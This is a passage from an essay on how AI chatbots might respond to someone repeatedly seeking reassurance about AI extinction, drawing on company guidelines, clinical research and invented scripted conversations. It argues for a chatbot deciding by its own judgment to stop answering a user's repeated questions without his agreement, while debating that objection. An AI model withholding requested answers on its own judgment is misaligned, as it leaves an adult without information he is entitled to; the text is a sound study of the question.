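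The constitution makes this harder by warning against the opposite mistake. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. They describe moralising as disrespectful and argue that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. They also warn that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They might therefore object to a fifth reply that simply tells Owen to see a therapist.

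It would be easier if Owen had decided in advance. Suppose he had told Claude that afternoon to answer at most one question a day about extinction. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be less wary of instructions that make it more cautious than of those that relax its usual behaviour, so it could readily accept this one. Then at one in the morning he tells Claude to forget the rule. He still has a right to make decisions about his own life, but he set the rule for moments like this. The afternoon instruction arguably better reflects what he wants, though the constitution's general advice leaves Claude to judge.

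The Model Spec leads to much the same difficulty. Its chain of command ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. Both of Owen's instructions come from the user, so the chatbot can't tell from this ranking alone which one reflects his real wishes.

A new part of the Spec might help, since Newsroom America reports that it explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A chatbot with access to Owen's earlier chats could notice that he asked the same question on Tuesday and Wednesday and that the answers didn't help for long, and treat this as a sign of trouble. It could also treat his habits as a preference and conclude that he likes gentle replies about extinction and should get more of them.

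OpenAI also defines human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Helping Owen close the app would arguably serve this better than a fifth summary of the experts' opinions. In its March account, OpenAI said it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them. Owen's last hour is a fair example of such time. But this commitment sets out the company's aim and doesn't specify when a model should end a conversation.

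Some smaller rules could make it easier to stop chatting. In 2025 OpenAI added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which could interrupt Owen whatever he was asking about. Anthropic tells Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 not to try to get another message from someone who is ready to leave. This would prevent the invitations to continue that were common in tests of commercial chatbots, but only once the person has shown that they want to stop, and people in a reassurance loop seldom say they have finished.

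### Pointing out the pattern

A friend might tell Owen that he has asked the same thing five times and that the answers don't seem to be helping. Claude's system prompts make it hard for Claude to do the same.

Anthropic tells both models to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, as Owen's would. When they notice one, they should raise their concerns kindly and change direction if necessary, but avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation." The rule makes some sense, because a list of Owen's earlier messages might well feel like an accusation. But the repetition is the main evidence that anything is wrong, so a model that follows the rule closely could raise a concern with Owen but would struggle to explain it.

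Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds stricter limits on what Claude can conclude about a user. Claude shouldn't name a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed, even casually, and it avoids claims about the user's mental state or motives. So it can't suggest to Owen that he may have OCD, and telling him that he is asking for relief rather than information might also break these rules. It may describe what he is going through, without giving it a clinical label, and suggest a doctor or therapist.

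The ban on labels can withhold useful information from the many people with OCD who don't know they have it. Owen could search for help much more effectively if he knew the word. But a chatbot that suggested OCD to everyone who asked five questions would often be wrong, and it could give some of them something new to check. Anthropic's caution seems reasonable for a single evening, but less so when someone reports that this has happened every night since March.

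Opus 5 also can't diagnose anyone, but it has a little more freedom because its prompt doesn't explicitly ban mentioning a condition the user hasn't named, and it allows accurate psychological terms where relevant. Two Claude models might therefore give people who describe the same experience different amounts of information about what could be wrong.

Anthropic's rule about recent events could accidentally cause trouble. It tells Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, to point people to web search whenever its knowledge could be out of date. This is good practice for most questions about the news, but if Owen asks about a resignation he read about that night, the chatbot may end an otherwise sensible reply by sending him to search for more.

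### What professional guidance adds

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory in November 2025 warning against using chatbots as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. This is sound advice if Owen's bad nights continue, but it is less useful at one in the morning, when no therapist is available and the chatbot has to reply.

OpenAI's definition of care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America. A model could reasonably treat therapists' advice to relatives, to offer support instead of another answer, as one of those norms. That would give it a reason to stop reassuring Owen even without a rule about OCD. But therapists give this advice for patients they have assessed and who ideally have agreed to it, and Owen is a stranger to the chatbot.

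Researchers have proposed pauses and user-set limits for chatbots. These measures depend less on a diagnosis, but there is not yet a trial of them that a professional body could base a rule on.

Laws on chatbots mostly deal with suicide, children and companion products. They don't specify what a general assistant should tell an adult who is afraid of AI.

### The fifth request

The table shows how the main rules apply to Owen's message. The entries are inferences, because none of these rules was written specifically for his case.

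| Guidance | What it favours | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 changes | A caring reply, a break and contact with real people | Owen fits none of the three areas well |
| The Model Spec of October 2026 | Truth about the uncertainty, and attention to what another answer is likely to do | Users direct the model's work, and Owen wants the answer again |
| Askell and Carlsmith's constitution | No false comfort, and concern for how he will be next month | He is an adult who can decide what is good for him |
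| Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt | His wellbeing before the question as he asked it | Claude should decline only if helping risks serious harm |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt | Raising a concern kindly and changing direction | No undisclosed diagnosis, guess at his motives or review of the conversation |
| Therapists' advice to relatives | Support without another answer | It assumes an assessment and, ideally, consent |

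The Opus 5 prompt has the most useful guidance for this case: Anthropic wants Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of their literal request, since "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". A fifth accurate summary of the expert surveys would be such a response. But the same prompt tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when there is a concrete and specific risk of serious harm. One more answer about AI probably doesn't meet that standard, because any harm from reassurance builds up over many nights.

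Claude could satisfy both instructions by not refusing outright. It could turn the conversation from extinction to how Owen is doing, but he might feel that the chatbot was avoiding the subject because the truth was bad. It could also repeat the true answer in a single sentence before turning to him, but that would give him the answer a fifth time, and reassurance may maintain the fear.

In both Claude prompts, Anthropic also instructs Claude to try to make sure, in ambiguous cases, that the person is happy and is approaching things in a healthy way. These goals go together for most users, but they conflict for Owen at one in the morning. The comforting answer would make him happier for about twenty minutes, while the healthier course would probably feel worse at first. Anthropic doesn't tell Claude which goal to prefer.

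OpenAI's rules lead to a similar choice. OpenAI explains faithfulness to human intent as helping people pursue what matters to them, which for Owen is presumably his daughter and a night's sleep, though the value could also be read as giving him the sentence he asked for. Under harm minimisation, the model should consider the foreseeable effects of what it does, and after four answers another question is easy to foresee. Both values favour a change of direction, as long as the model gives more weight to the pattern of repeated questions than to the latest message.

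A chatbot's answer may also depend on where Owen uses it. Businesses can build products on Claude and restrict what it talks about. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a business that tells Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and think Claude should simply comply. If Owen typed his question into the chat window on his bank's website, the chatbot might refuse to give even a first answer, for reasons unrelated to his anxiety.

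Owen can remove most of these conflicts in an ordinary chatbot by opening a new conversation. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows a user's full situation. Unless the chatbot has a memory of the earlier chats, his fifth request then looks like the first message from a worried man who has read the news, and nearly all of these rules favour answering it.

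## Telling a compulsive question from an ordinary one

Owen's question "Is AI going to kill everyone?" is ordinary when he first types it but compulsive by one in the morning, even though the words are the same. A chatbot can tell the difference only from the context, and it sees only part of the context.

### What shows in the conversation

The most visible sign of a compulsive question is that the person asks it again in new words. Rewording is weak evidence by itself, because people also rephrase a question when the first answer missed the point. It is stronger evidence when the person shows that they understand and accept the answer by repeating it correctly, but then asks again, as in "I know most experts think it's unlikely, but are you sure?"

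Another sign is a demand for more certainty than the subject allows. Halldorsson and Salkovskis define excessive reassurance seeking as an attempt to feel more certain of being safe from harm. Six of their ten participants with OCD gave the need for certainty as a motive, but it was not a motive for those with health anxiety. A person can therefore ask compulsively without demanding a guarantee.

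Relief that fades is stronger evidence of a compulsive question than urgency ("please, just tell me"), since anyone can be upset by the news. If Owen writes "thanks, that helps" at midnight and returns with the same worry at 12:20, the conversation shows that his relief lasted at most twenty minutes. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes how the writer felt reassured by answers but still wanted to check again.

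Sometimes people say that they are seeking reassurance. One forum user in Barkhuff's study wrote, in Barkhuff's rewording, "I want to stop, because it's just me seeking reassurance". If someone tells a chatbot this, the statement is better evidence of compulsion than any count of their questions.

These signs come from other fears and from people's own accounts. No study found so far has checked them against clinicians' judgements of real conversations about AI.

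### What stays out of sight

A chatbot has no record of Owen's earlier web searches, his call to his sister or any diagnosis he may have. In a typed chat it also can't hear his voice, and when he stops writing, it can't detect whether he is asleep or has opened another app.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from even a full transcript, because two people can write similar things while one is agitated and the other is calm. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least. The paper is a clinical opinion piece rather than an experiment, but its argument fits Owen and his sister Ruth, who could send the same first message.

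Language models can be good at recognizing OCD when they have enough information. In *Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals* (Kim, Leonte and colleagues, 2024), three models named OCD as the most likely diagnosis in 49 of 51 trials with written case descriptions. In earlier studies using such descriptions, primary care doctors identified OCD about half the time. But each description included the relevant history, which Owen's message doesn't. The comparison cases all described other psychiatric disorders, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would diagnose OCD in a healthy person who asks a lot of questions.

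*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* gave models transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 108 early-career clinicians watched the recordings. The best models got 72% of items right, slightly more than the typical clinician. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there. The models more often marked items "not assessable", especially those that depended on watching the patient. Similar caution would suit a chatbot talking to Owen, because it has far less to go on than a psychiatric interview provides.

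A chatbot can almost never tell from one message whether a question is compulsive, unless the person describes their history of asking it, as in "I've asked this thirty times tonight and I can't stop."

### What memory would add, and what it would cost

A chatbot with memory could connect the questions Owen asks in separate chats. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people keep returning for support, each turn can look ordinary even though the history shows a pattern.

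*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ChatGPT already carries some warning signs from one conversation to the next in "safety summaries". These are short factual notes that it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries cover only those dangers. A similar note could record that Owen had asked the same question on nine nights this month. It would not name a disorder, and it would expire.

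Even an assistant that remembers earlier chats may not reply well. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated long chat histories based on the real chats of 22 people and inserted a mental health crisis halfway through. After the crisis, an assistant with memory timed its advice worse than in matched conversations without a crisis. It mostly gave advice too early, particularly when the simulated person's recovery had stalled. An assistant that remembered Owen's bad nights might likewise urge him to stop asking before he was ready to try.

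The loss of privacy is considerable. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a news report on the same study, ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without the user's direct involvement, and some of them were guesses. When one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that they loved Nirvana. A few late-night questions about extinction could likewise lead ChatGPT to record a guess about someone's mental health.

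InternetUA notes that OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected their data, and that people can turn memory off. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a mismatch that this setting may not fix. People think of a health question as a passing consultation, while the system can record it as a lasting trait. The record itself would frighten some people with OCD, since worries about privacy were a common obsession in Barkhuff's sample. It may be fairest to make this kind of memory opt-in and let people see exactly what it holds, though those who don't recognise their problem are unlikely to turn it on.

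### How well software finds such patterns

The closest attempt to detect compulsive asking largely failed because its data contained almost no examples. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that adults had with the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. It defined 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and tested whether open models could detect them. The models performed satisfactorily on 12, but none detected "compulsive return behavior", which occurred only once in the collection. Human annotators also agreed least on this behaviour, so it may need a clearer definition before software can detect it.

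Signs spread over a conversation are harder to pick up than signs in one message. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote an everyday conversation of 21 turns in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time. Experienced mental health support workers decided how strongly the assistant should respond.

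| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely changed what they expected when the signs were spread out, so the drop is a fault in the models. An older Claude model scored the replies and could have favoured the Claude models, though its scores closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 80. The test also left out the system prompts and safety filters that companies add to their products. Owen's repetition might be easier to notice than five different signs because it is all about one thing, or harder because each of his questions is reasonable and he needn't mention distress.

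Mental health detectors have scored much higher on public posts than on private chats. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports a score of 0.95 for detecting anxiety in 286,994 Reddit posts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, Sehgal and colleagues reached only 0.59 for identifying people with at least moderate depressive symptoms from their ChatGPT histories. About 34% of the people their model picked out had such symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, and the model missed half of the people who had them. They concluded that it was too weak for screening. The two studies looked for different conditions, and they also used different kinds of writing. People often post on Reddit to describe their anxiety, whereas a ChatGPT history is full of recipes and emails.

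The time of day is also weak evidence that a question is compulsive. People with more depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Many people who use a chatbot at one in the morning are working a night shift or feeding a baby.

### A thousand people who keep asking

Even a good detector would make many mistakes. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people repeatedly ask a chatbot about AI doom, and 50 of them do so compulsively. The detector catches 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%).

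| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in a compulsion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Asking for another reason | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 people and is right about 40 of them, or 30%. Most of the flags are wrong because people who aren't compulsive far outnumber those who are. OpenAI makes the same point about its own monitoring by comparing it to medical testing, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease is rare.

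Catching more of the compulsive askers would hardly make the detector's flags more accurate. Even if it found all 50, only 34% of its flags would be right. Reducing the share of ordinary askers it wrongly flags from 10% to 2% would help more, making 68% of its flags right.

How often a detector's flags are right depends on how common the problem is among the people tested. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues, most of them at the company Sword Health, describe a system they built to detect risk of self-harm or violence. It caught 92% of risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. About two-thirds of the simulated conversations in that test were risky, so 92% of its flags were right. If a detector with the same error rates were applied to the invented thousand, only 24% of its flags would be right. The system was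 also much worse at picking out the individual messages that showed risk, catching only 57%. That may be the more important figure for a chatbot that has to decide whether to change course now.

So a chatbot's reply to someone it has flagged must also be a good reply to someone flagged by mistake. The chatbot should not refuse to discuss AI any further, or suggest a disorder because of the flag alone. One of the 95 might be a doctoral student comparing expert surveys, and she should still get her answer. If the reply also asks briefly whether the answers are helping, that takes her only a few seconds.

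### Four people who might look like Owen

The student is the easiest to mistake for Owen, because she may ask forty questions in an evening. But her questions usually move on to new points. Once she knows how many researchers answered a survey, she asks who didn't answer, and then whether that biases the result. A journalist may ask the same question five times to see whether the chatbot changes its story, and a campaigner may sound as urgent as Owen. All of them need full answers and sources, without a remark about anxiety. A few people will be both researchers and compulsive askers, and the chatbot can't tell from the number of questions whether they are asking for research or out of compulsion.

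Someone else may be grieving because, after years of thinking about AI, they have concluded that disaster is likely. They may return to the subject every night, but they seldom ask the chatbot to tell them that disaster isn't coming. They need someone to take their sadness seriously without trying to argue them out of the belief. It would be mistaken and unkind for the chatbot to treat their grief as a compulsive ritual that it should interrupt.

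A person with a delusion may write that an AI is already watching them through the phone, and they are likely to ask how to stop it. The chatbot shouldn't agree. It also shouldn't avoid the subject, because someone who already suspects a plot could take silence as confirmation. It should say calmly that it has no evidence of this. The person also needs to talk to someone they trust or a clinician, urgently if they might act on the belief. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technological folie à deux* that a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's suspicions. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. The researchers add that current filters catch open crises better than these early signs.

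Despair can also look like a question about the future. "Is there any point in still being here if AI kills us all by 2030?" may be a remark about pensions or a sign of suicidal thinking. The chatbot should ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide and, if so, help them reach emergency or crisis support. This takes priority over any concern about giving reassurance. The lack of an obvious warning sign is poor evidence that someone is safe. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. When last seen, 88% of them had been judged at low or no immediate risk.

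These states can overlap with a compulsion. One of Barkhuff's posters had asked an AI for reassurance during an OCD spiral because they feared they would harm themselves without it. A chatbot that treated the request only as reassurance seeking, and withheld the answer, would have missed the risk of self-harm.

### Does this treat concern as an illness?

Many people with good reasons to worry about AI will dislike the idea of a detector for compulsive questions. It could treat a political and scientific warning as a symptom, and the companies the warning is about would own it. Those companies would benefit if frightened users talked about their feelings instead of what the companies were building, and the detector could have that effect even if nobody intended it.

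A chatbot should judge whether a question is compulsive by the pattern of asking, not by the belief behind it. Someone who asks about extinction forty times a night may need help even if they put the chance at 1%, while a single question from someone who puts it at 90% is no sign of compulsion. Halldorsson and Salkovskis' definition fits this test because it doesn't require the fear to be false. They describe severely anxious people as overestimating the danger, but nobody can establish that anyone is doing so with AI, so a chatbot shouldn't assume it.

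This answers the objection in principle but not entirely in practice. People who take AI risk seriously ask about it more than others do, so they will be wrongly flagged more often. The answer also fails if a company flags users by topic. Barkhuff's idea of responding differently to common OCD themes, if applied to AI extinction, would treat everyone who raised the subject as a possible patient.

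Outsiders could check whether a detector is fair by replacing AI with cancer or an asteroid in a conversation and seeing whether the detector flags it equally often. They could also test it on an invented user who keeps demanding confirmation that AI is perfectly safe because any doubt is unbearable. If the detector flagged only people who sounded worried about AI companies, the critics would be right to call it unfair.

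## Composing the reply, from the first question to the tenth

A chatbot can rarely be sure whether it is talking to someone like Owen or to a doctoral student comparing expert surveys, so it needs a way of replying that works for both. Nobody has tested such an approach on fear of AI, and most of the evidence from other fears is about what relatives should say. Therapists' habits are not much of a guide either. *Therapists’ beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* reports that therapists commonly give in when patients ask for reassurance and are generally unsure how to handle these requests.

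### Five policies, ten questions

Suppose Owen asks about extinction ten times in one night. The student also asks ten questions, all different, and a detector wrongly flags her halfway through. A chatbot could follow any of five policies with them.

| Policy | Effect on Owen's reassurance loop | Honesty | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort every time | Probably keeps it going | Poor once the comfort goes beyond the evidence | She gets soothing words instead of figures |
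| Balanced facts every time | Probably keeps it going, with new details to question | Good | She gets everything she needs |
| Refuse the subject | Ends it in this chat, but it may move elsewhere | Says nothing false, but withholds public information | She has to find another source |
| Send the user to a therapist at once | Leaves the question open, so he will probably ask again | Implies a problem that nobody has established | She is puzzled or insulted |
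| Answer once fully, then offer support | May weaken it, or may send him elsewhere | Good, if the chatbot is open about why it has stopped | She has to explain herself once |

Comforting Owen soon conflicts with being honest, because each reply has to sound surer than the last to reassure him as much. Comforting Callum doesn't have to, since "No, it won't punish you" is as true the tenth time as the first. The only reason to stop saying it is that hearing it again may keep him asking.

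Giving balanced facts every time is the safest policy for a chatbot that can't detect repetition, because everyone with a real question gets an answer. But a conscientious chatbot will try to add something new each time. By the tenth reply, Owen may have a dozen estimates and several new experts to look up, and any of them can start another worry.

Refusing to discuss a subject can make it look more dangerous, as LessWrong's ban on the basilisk did. Owen might take a refusal to discuss extinction as a sign that the danger is real, especially if the company behind the chatbot also builds the AI he is afraid of. Barkhuff's suggestion that chatbots decline repeated questions is milder, since everyone would get at least one answer.

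Sending Owen to a therapist at once would be premature after one bad evening, and he would learn nothing about AI from a referral. For some people, a referral even strengthens the compulsion. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, gave three chatbots a question from an imagined user with chest pain. Doctors had already judged the pain harmless more than 20 times and advised the user to stop seeking reassurance. Google's Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see one if worried.

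The last policy gives Owen the information he lacks, then switches to support. *Reassurance and its alternatives* (Halldórsson and Salkovskis, 2023) explores the same shift from reassurance to support with patients in therapy. The main doubt is whether this shift also suits a stranger who hasn't agreed to it.

### The first answer

The first answer should be true, self-contained and no longer than about four sentences. OCD Action, a British charity, distinguishes assurance, which is making sure of something, from reassurance, which is making sure of it again. Owen's first question is a request for assurance, and a chatbot has no good reason to withhold it.

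A short answer gives Owen fewer phrases to pick over. Users may also prefer it, since people interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing*, a study of chatbots and mental health, were frustrated by irrelevant or overly long replies. But an answer that is too short can look evasive. "Experts think it's unlikely" leaves out the reason some of them are worried, and Owen will find that reason within minutes if he searches.

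The reply should then end without a question or an offer to say more. In Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025), a writer with OCD describes asking ChatGPT about her low mood one evening. It sympathised and asked whether she would like to talk about the past week or two, and she did so for an hour. She later decided that ChatGPT had been feeding her rumination, the habit of going over the same thoughts. We can't tell from one person's account how often this happens, but leaving out the closing question does little harm, since Owen can always write again.

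*Can I Trust My Body?* proposes "Closure" as a design aim for chatbots, which means helping people stop repeatedly checking or asking for reassurance. It also warns against counting a suggestion to stop as success. Owen might close the app because he feels better, is annoyed or has opened another one, and only his later behaviour could show which.

### The first repeat

When Owen asks the same thing again, the chatbot should point to its first answer instead of rewriting it. If it rewords the answer, he can compare the two versions and wonder why "unlikely" has become "quite unlikely". The chatbot can then mention the pattern in one tentative sentence, such as "I could be wrong, but the answers don't seem to be helping for long." This describes what has happened in the conversation and doesn't suggest a disorder.

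The remark has to be gentle. In its information sheet *Responding to Reassurance-Seeking*, the Centre for Clinical Interventions, an Australian health service, warns relatives against judging the person ("Why do you keep asking?") or dismissing the worry ("Stop thinking about it"). People can also resist correction because they feel pushed, a reaction psychologists call reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compares three styles a chatbot could use to correct a user's behaviour, and describes a trade-off between reactance and engagement. A less engaging reply would do Owen no harm at one in the morning, so the chatbot can put avoiding reactance first.

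The chatbot should also say that it will go through the surveys if the person needs them for something, so that the student can easily correct it. Owen could also say he needs them when he really wants comfort. That risk is worth taking, because the alternative is to make the student prove she isn't ill.

### From answers to support

If he asks again, the chatbot should stop discussing the odds and offer no new expert, argument or probability, however relevant. It can respond to his distress instead, just as relatives can acknowledge how someone feels without discussing what that person fears. The Centre for Clinical Interventions suggests saying "I can see you're worried about this."

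Philpot, Thwaites and Freeston (2022), in *Understanding why people with OCD do what they do*, explain why such a reply may still answer the person. In their example, someone with violent intrusive thoughts asks a partner, "Do you think I am a good person?" Depending on the moment, the question could mean "just say I'm not awful", "help me, I'm struggling" or "answer, so that we can get on with the day". They advise relatives to separate care and encouragement from the part that belongs to the OCD. Owen's fifth question may also be partly a request for company, and the chatbot can respond to that part.

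A warm reply can also do harm. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a simulated teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and has an appointment booked. She says that reassurance helps "for maybe twelve minutes" and wants someone to sit with her rather than solve the problem. AI judges scored the older GPT-4.1 at 9.0 for holding back advice and GPT-5 at 4.5. GPT-4.1's reply was warm, but it also agreed that sometimes the best we can do is keep repeating "kind, true things to ourselves". Many people would find that helpful, but for someone with OCD it could become a mental compulsion. A high score for restraint therefore doesn't mean a reply is safe for a person in a reassurance loop.

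Next, the chatbot can suggest something small and dull to do for the coming hour, such as leaving the phone in the kitchen and folding the washing. *ChatOCD*, a therapist's article for the American hospital Sheppard Pratt, tells people with OCD to let time lower their distress instead of using ChatGPT to do it. The chatbot shouldn't promise that folding the washing will make the fear go away, because Owen may then start checking whether it has worked.

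By the tenth question, the reply should be down to a sentence or two. A new paragraph of sympathy each time would reward asking much as a new answer would. People can also take silence as reassurance. Philpot and colleagues describe someone who tells a relative that they have closed the front door, without checking it, and takes the relative's lack of reaction as proof that all is well. Owen could do the same by typing, "So I'll assume we're fine, then." The chatbot can reply, "I'll leave that with you."

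If Owen's bad nights continue, he needs human care. The chatbot can suggest a doctor or therapist and name exposure and response prevention, which gives him something to search for without diagnosing him. For *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Frank (2026) interviewed 24 people who reported having OCD, and many accepted AI as an addition to clinicians but not as a replacement. One participant said that treating OCD as ordinary anxiety makes it "a lot worse", and that care which doesn't help can leave a person more isolated. A chatbot that offers Owen breathing exercises every night could make this mistake.

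### What overrides the steps

Any sign of suicide risk overrides all of this. The chatbot should ask about it directly, point to crisis support, and stay in the conversation. It should end with a question, despite the usual rule against doing so, because it needs a reply. It can also repeat a true, comforting answer if that helps the person stay safe, because their life matters far more than avoiding another round of reassurance.

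Current models don't reliably do this well. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports that chatbots flagged only 56.6% of self-harm prompts, even explicit ones. Some models ended high-risk conversations abruptly and without explanation, which left users feeling abandoned or disoriented. A company that trained a chatbot to stop answering repeated questions would have to make sure it still responded to someone in danger.

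Some people with OCD have unwanted thoughts of suicide that horrify them. Zaboski and colleagues tell clinicians to assess such thoughts separately from a real wish to die. A chatbot can't make this distinction safely, so it should treat the risk as real and involve a human.

The steps also don't suit someone who seems psychotic. Pointing out that the answers don't help for long means little to a person who is certain that an AI is watching them. They need calm disagreement and help from other people instead.

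The last override is a new question of fact, which the chatbot should answer properly even after nine repeats of the old one. If Owen asks how to contact his member of parliament about AI safety, the chatbot should tell him. If he then returns to extinction, it can continue from the step it had reached. Some questions are only partly new. Owen may ask whether optimistic experts have a motive for playing down the danger. That is a fair question, but he asks it for the same reason as the first, so the chatbot can answer the new part once, in one sentence.

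### Owen's night, line by line

The following conversation is invented. In the last column, "direct" means evidence about AI itself, "other fears" means clinical evidence or advice about other fears, and "argument" means reasoning that nobody has tested.

| What Owen asks | The chatbot's line | Reason for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI going to kill everyone? | "Nobody knows. Most experts in the surveys think extinction is unlikely, though many take the risk seriously and a few think it's likely." | He hasn't had an answer yet, and this one is true | Direct |
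| | "The main worry is that nobody has a reliable way to control AI far more capable than people. Many researchers are working on that." | He would soon find this out anyway | Direct |
| Do the optimistic experts have a motive? | "Some do, and so do some of the people sounding the alarm, so motives don't settle it." | Part of the question is new | Argument |
| Twenty minutes later: are you sure it's unlikely? | "My first answer still stands, including the part about not knowing." | It gives him no new wording to examine | Argument |
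| | "I could be wrong, but the answers don't seem to be helping for long. If you need the surveys for something, tell me and I'll go through them." | It mentions the pattern without a diagnosis and gives the student a way out | Other fears; argument for the way out |
| Please, just tell me it won't happen. | "I can't honestly promise that. My first answer wasn't a softened version of something worse." | A promise would be false, and a bare refusal could sound like bad news | Direct; argument for the second sentence |
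| | "If it's all right with you, I'll stop going over it tonight, because I don't think another answer would help." | It explains the change and asks him to agree | Other fears |
| | "You sound worn out. You could leave the phone in the kitchen and fold some washing, even if the worry comes with you." | It offers support and help with the next hour, without promising relief | Other fears |
| It's been like this for weeks. Will my daughter grow up? | "I can see how much you love her. I'm going to leave that question alone tonight." | It responds to the feeling and stays consistent | Other fears |
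| | "As it's been weeks, please talk to a doctor or therapist. You could ask about exposure and response prevention, a treatment for people who get stuck checking a fear." | It names a treatment, not a disorder | Other fears |
| The tenth request: but is it unlikely? | "I'm leaving it there. I hope you get some rest." | Nothing in it invites another message | Argument |

The line about a softened version is itself a small piece of reassurance. The chatbot should include it because Owen is likely to misread the refusal, but should say it only once. He can check it against the first answer, which mentioned both the uncertainty and the reason for concern.

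### Callum's night

The chatbot can give Callum a firmer first answer than it gives Owen, but Callum needs more care once it stops answering. He is afraid of an AI, and an AI that suddenly won't discuss the subject could seem to be taking sides.

| What Callum asks | The chatbot's line | Reason for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a future AI punish me for not helping to build it? | "No. There's no good reason to expect that, and you don't need to do anything about it." | Hedging would make the threat sound more credible than it is | Argument, about the basilisk itself |
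| | "The threat could only work on someone who knew the AI's mind well enough to tell a bluff from a real commitment, and nobody does." | One good objection is enough, and five would give him five things to check | Argument |
| What if I'm already in its simulation? | "There's no evidence that you are, and you still couldn't know what its maker wanted." | This version is new to the conversation | Argument |
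| I know all that and I'm still scared. Can you go through it once more? | "You say you know it and you're still scared, so I doubt another round would help." | It uses his own words instead of guessing at his motives | Other fears |
| Are you refusing because it's true? | "No. I've stopped because you've had my answer, and it hasn't changed." | It corrects a likely misreading, once | Argument |
| Did thinking about it tonight make things worse for me? | "My first answer covers that. It's a miserable thought to have, and you can leave it there without arguing with it." | It encourages him to leave out the silent promise and the rebuttals | Other fears |
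| | "You mentioned a lecture at nine. Packing your bag would be a good thing to do now." | It gives him something to do while the thought is still there | Other fears |
| It's been two years. | "That's a long time to live with this. Your university's counselling service could help you find someone who offers exposure and response prevention." | It points him to human care | Other fears |

A therapist who knew Callum might use humour. When clients ask yet again whether they are bad people, the therapist at Sheppard Pratt sometimes tells them that yes, they are absolutely terrible, and what else is new? Those clients know her and understand the treatment. A chatbot that told Callum "Yes, the basilisk is coming for you" could terrify him.

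### Who decides when to stop?

An obvious objection is that the chatbot has no right to decide that an adult has had enough answers. Clinical advice to relatives supports this objection. Philpot and colleagues say that the person with OCD should decide which behaviours to change and when, and that relatives should step back only once that person agrees and is ready. Owen has not agreed to any change. The Centre for Clinical Interventions also warns that changing a long-standing habit without telling the other person can be very distressing and confusing.

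The stepwise reply takes less away from him than it may seem to. He can still reread the first answer and ask anything new, and the chatbot has told him its reason for stopping. But even when it is polite, the chatbot is withholding something he wants.

If Owen replies that he understands and wants the answer anyway, the chatbot's best compromise is probably to repeat its first answer word for word. This respects his choice without giving him new material. Reading the same paragraph four times might also convince him, better than any remark about his behaviour, that he isn't going to learn anything more. Nobody has tested this, and some people might find the repetition soothing enough to keep asking.

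Owen may also give different answers at different times of day. Philpot and colleagues cite a study that questioned people with OCD ten times a day for six days and found that their insight into the disorder fluctuated substantially. It is therefore better for Owen and the chatbot to make any agreements during the day.

### If he opens another chatbot

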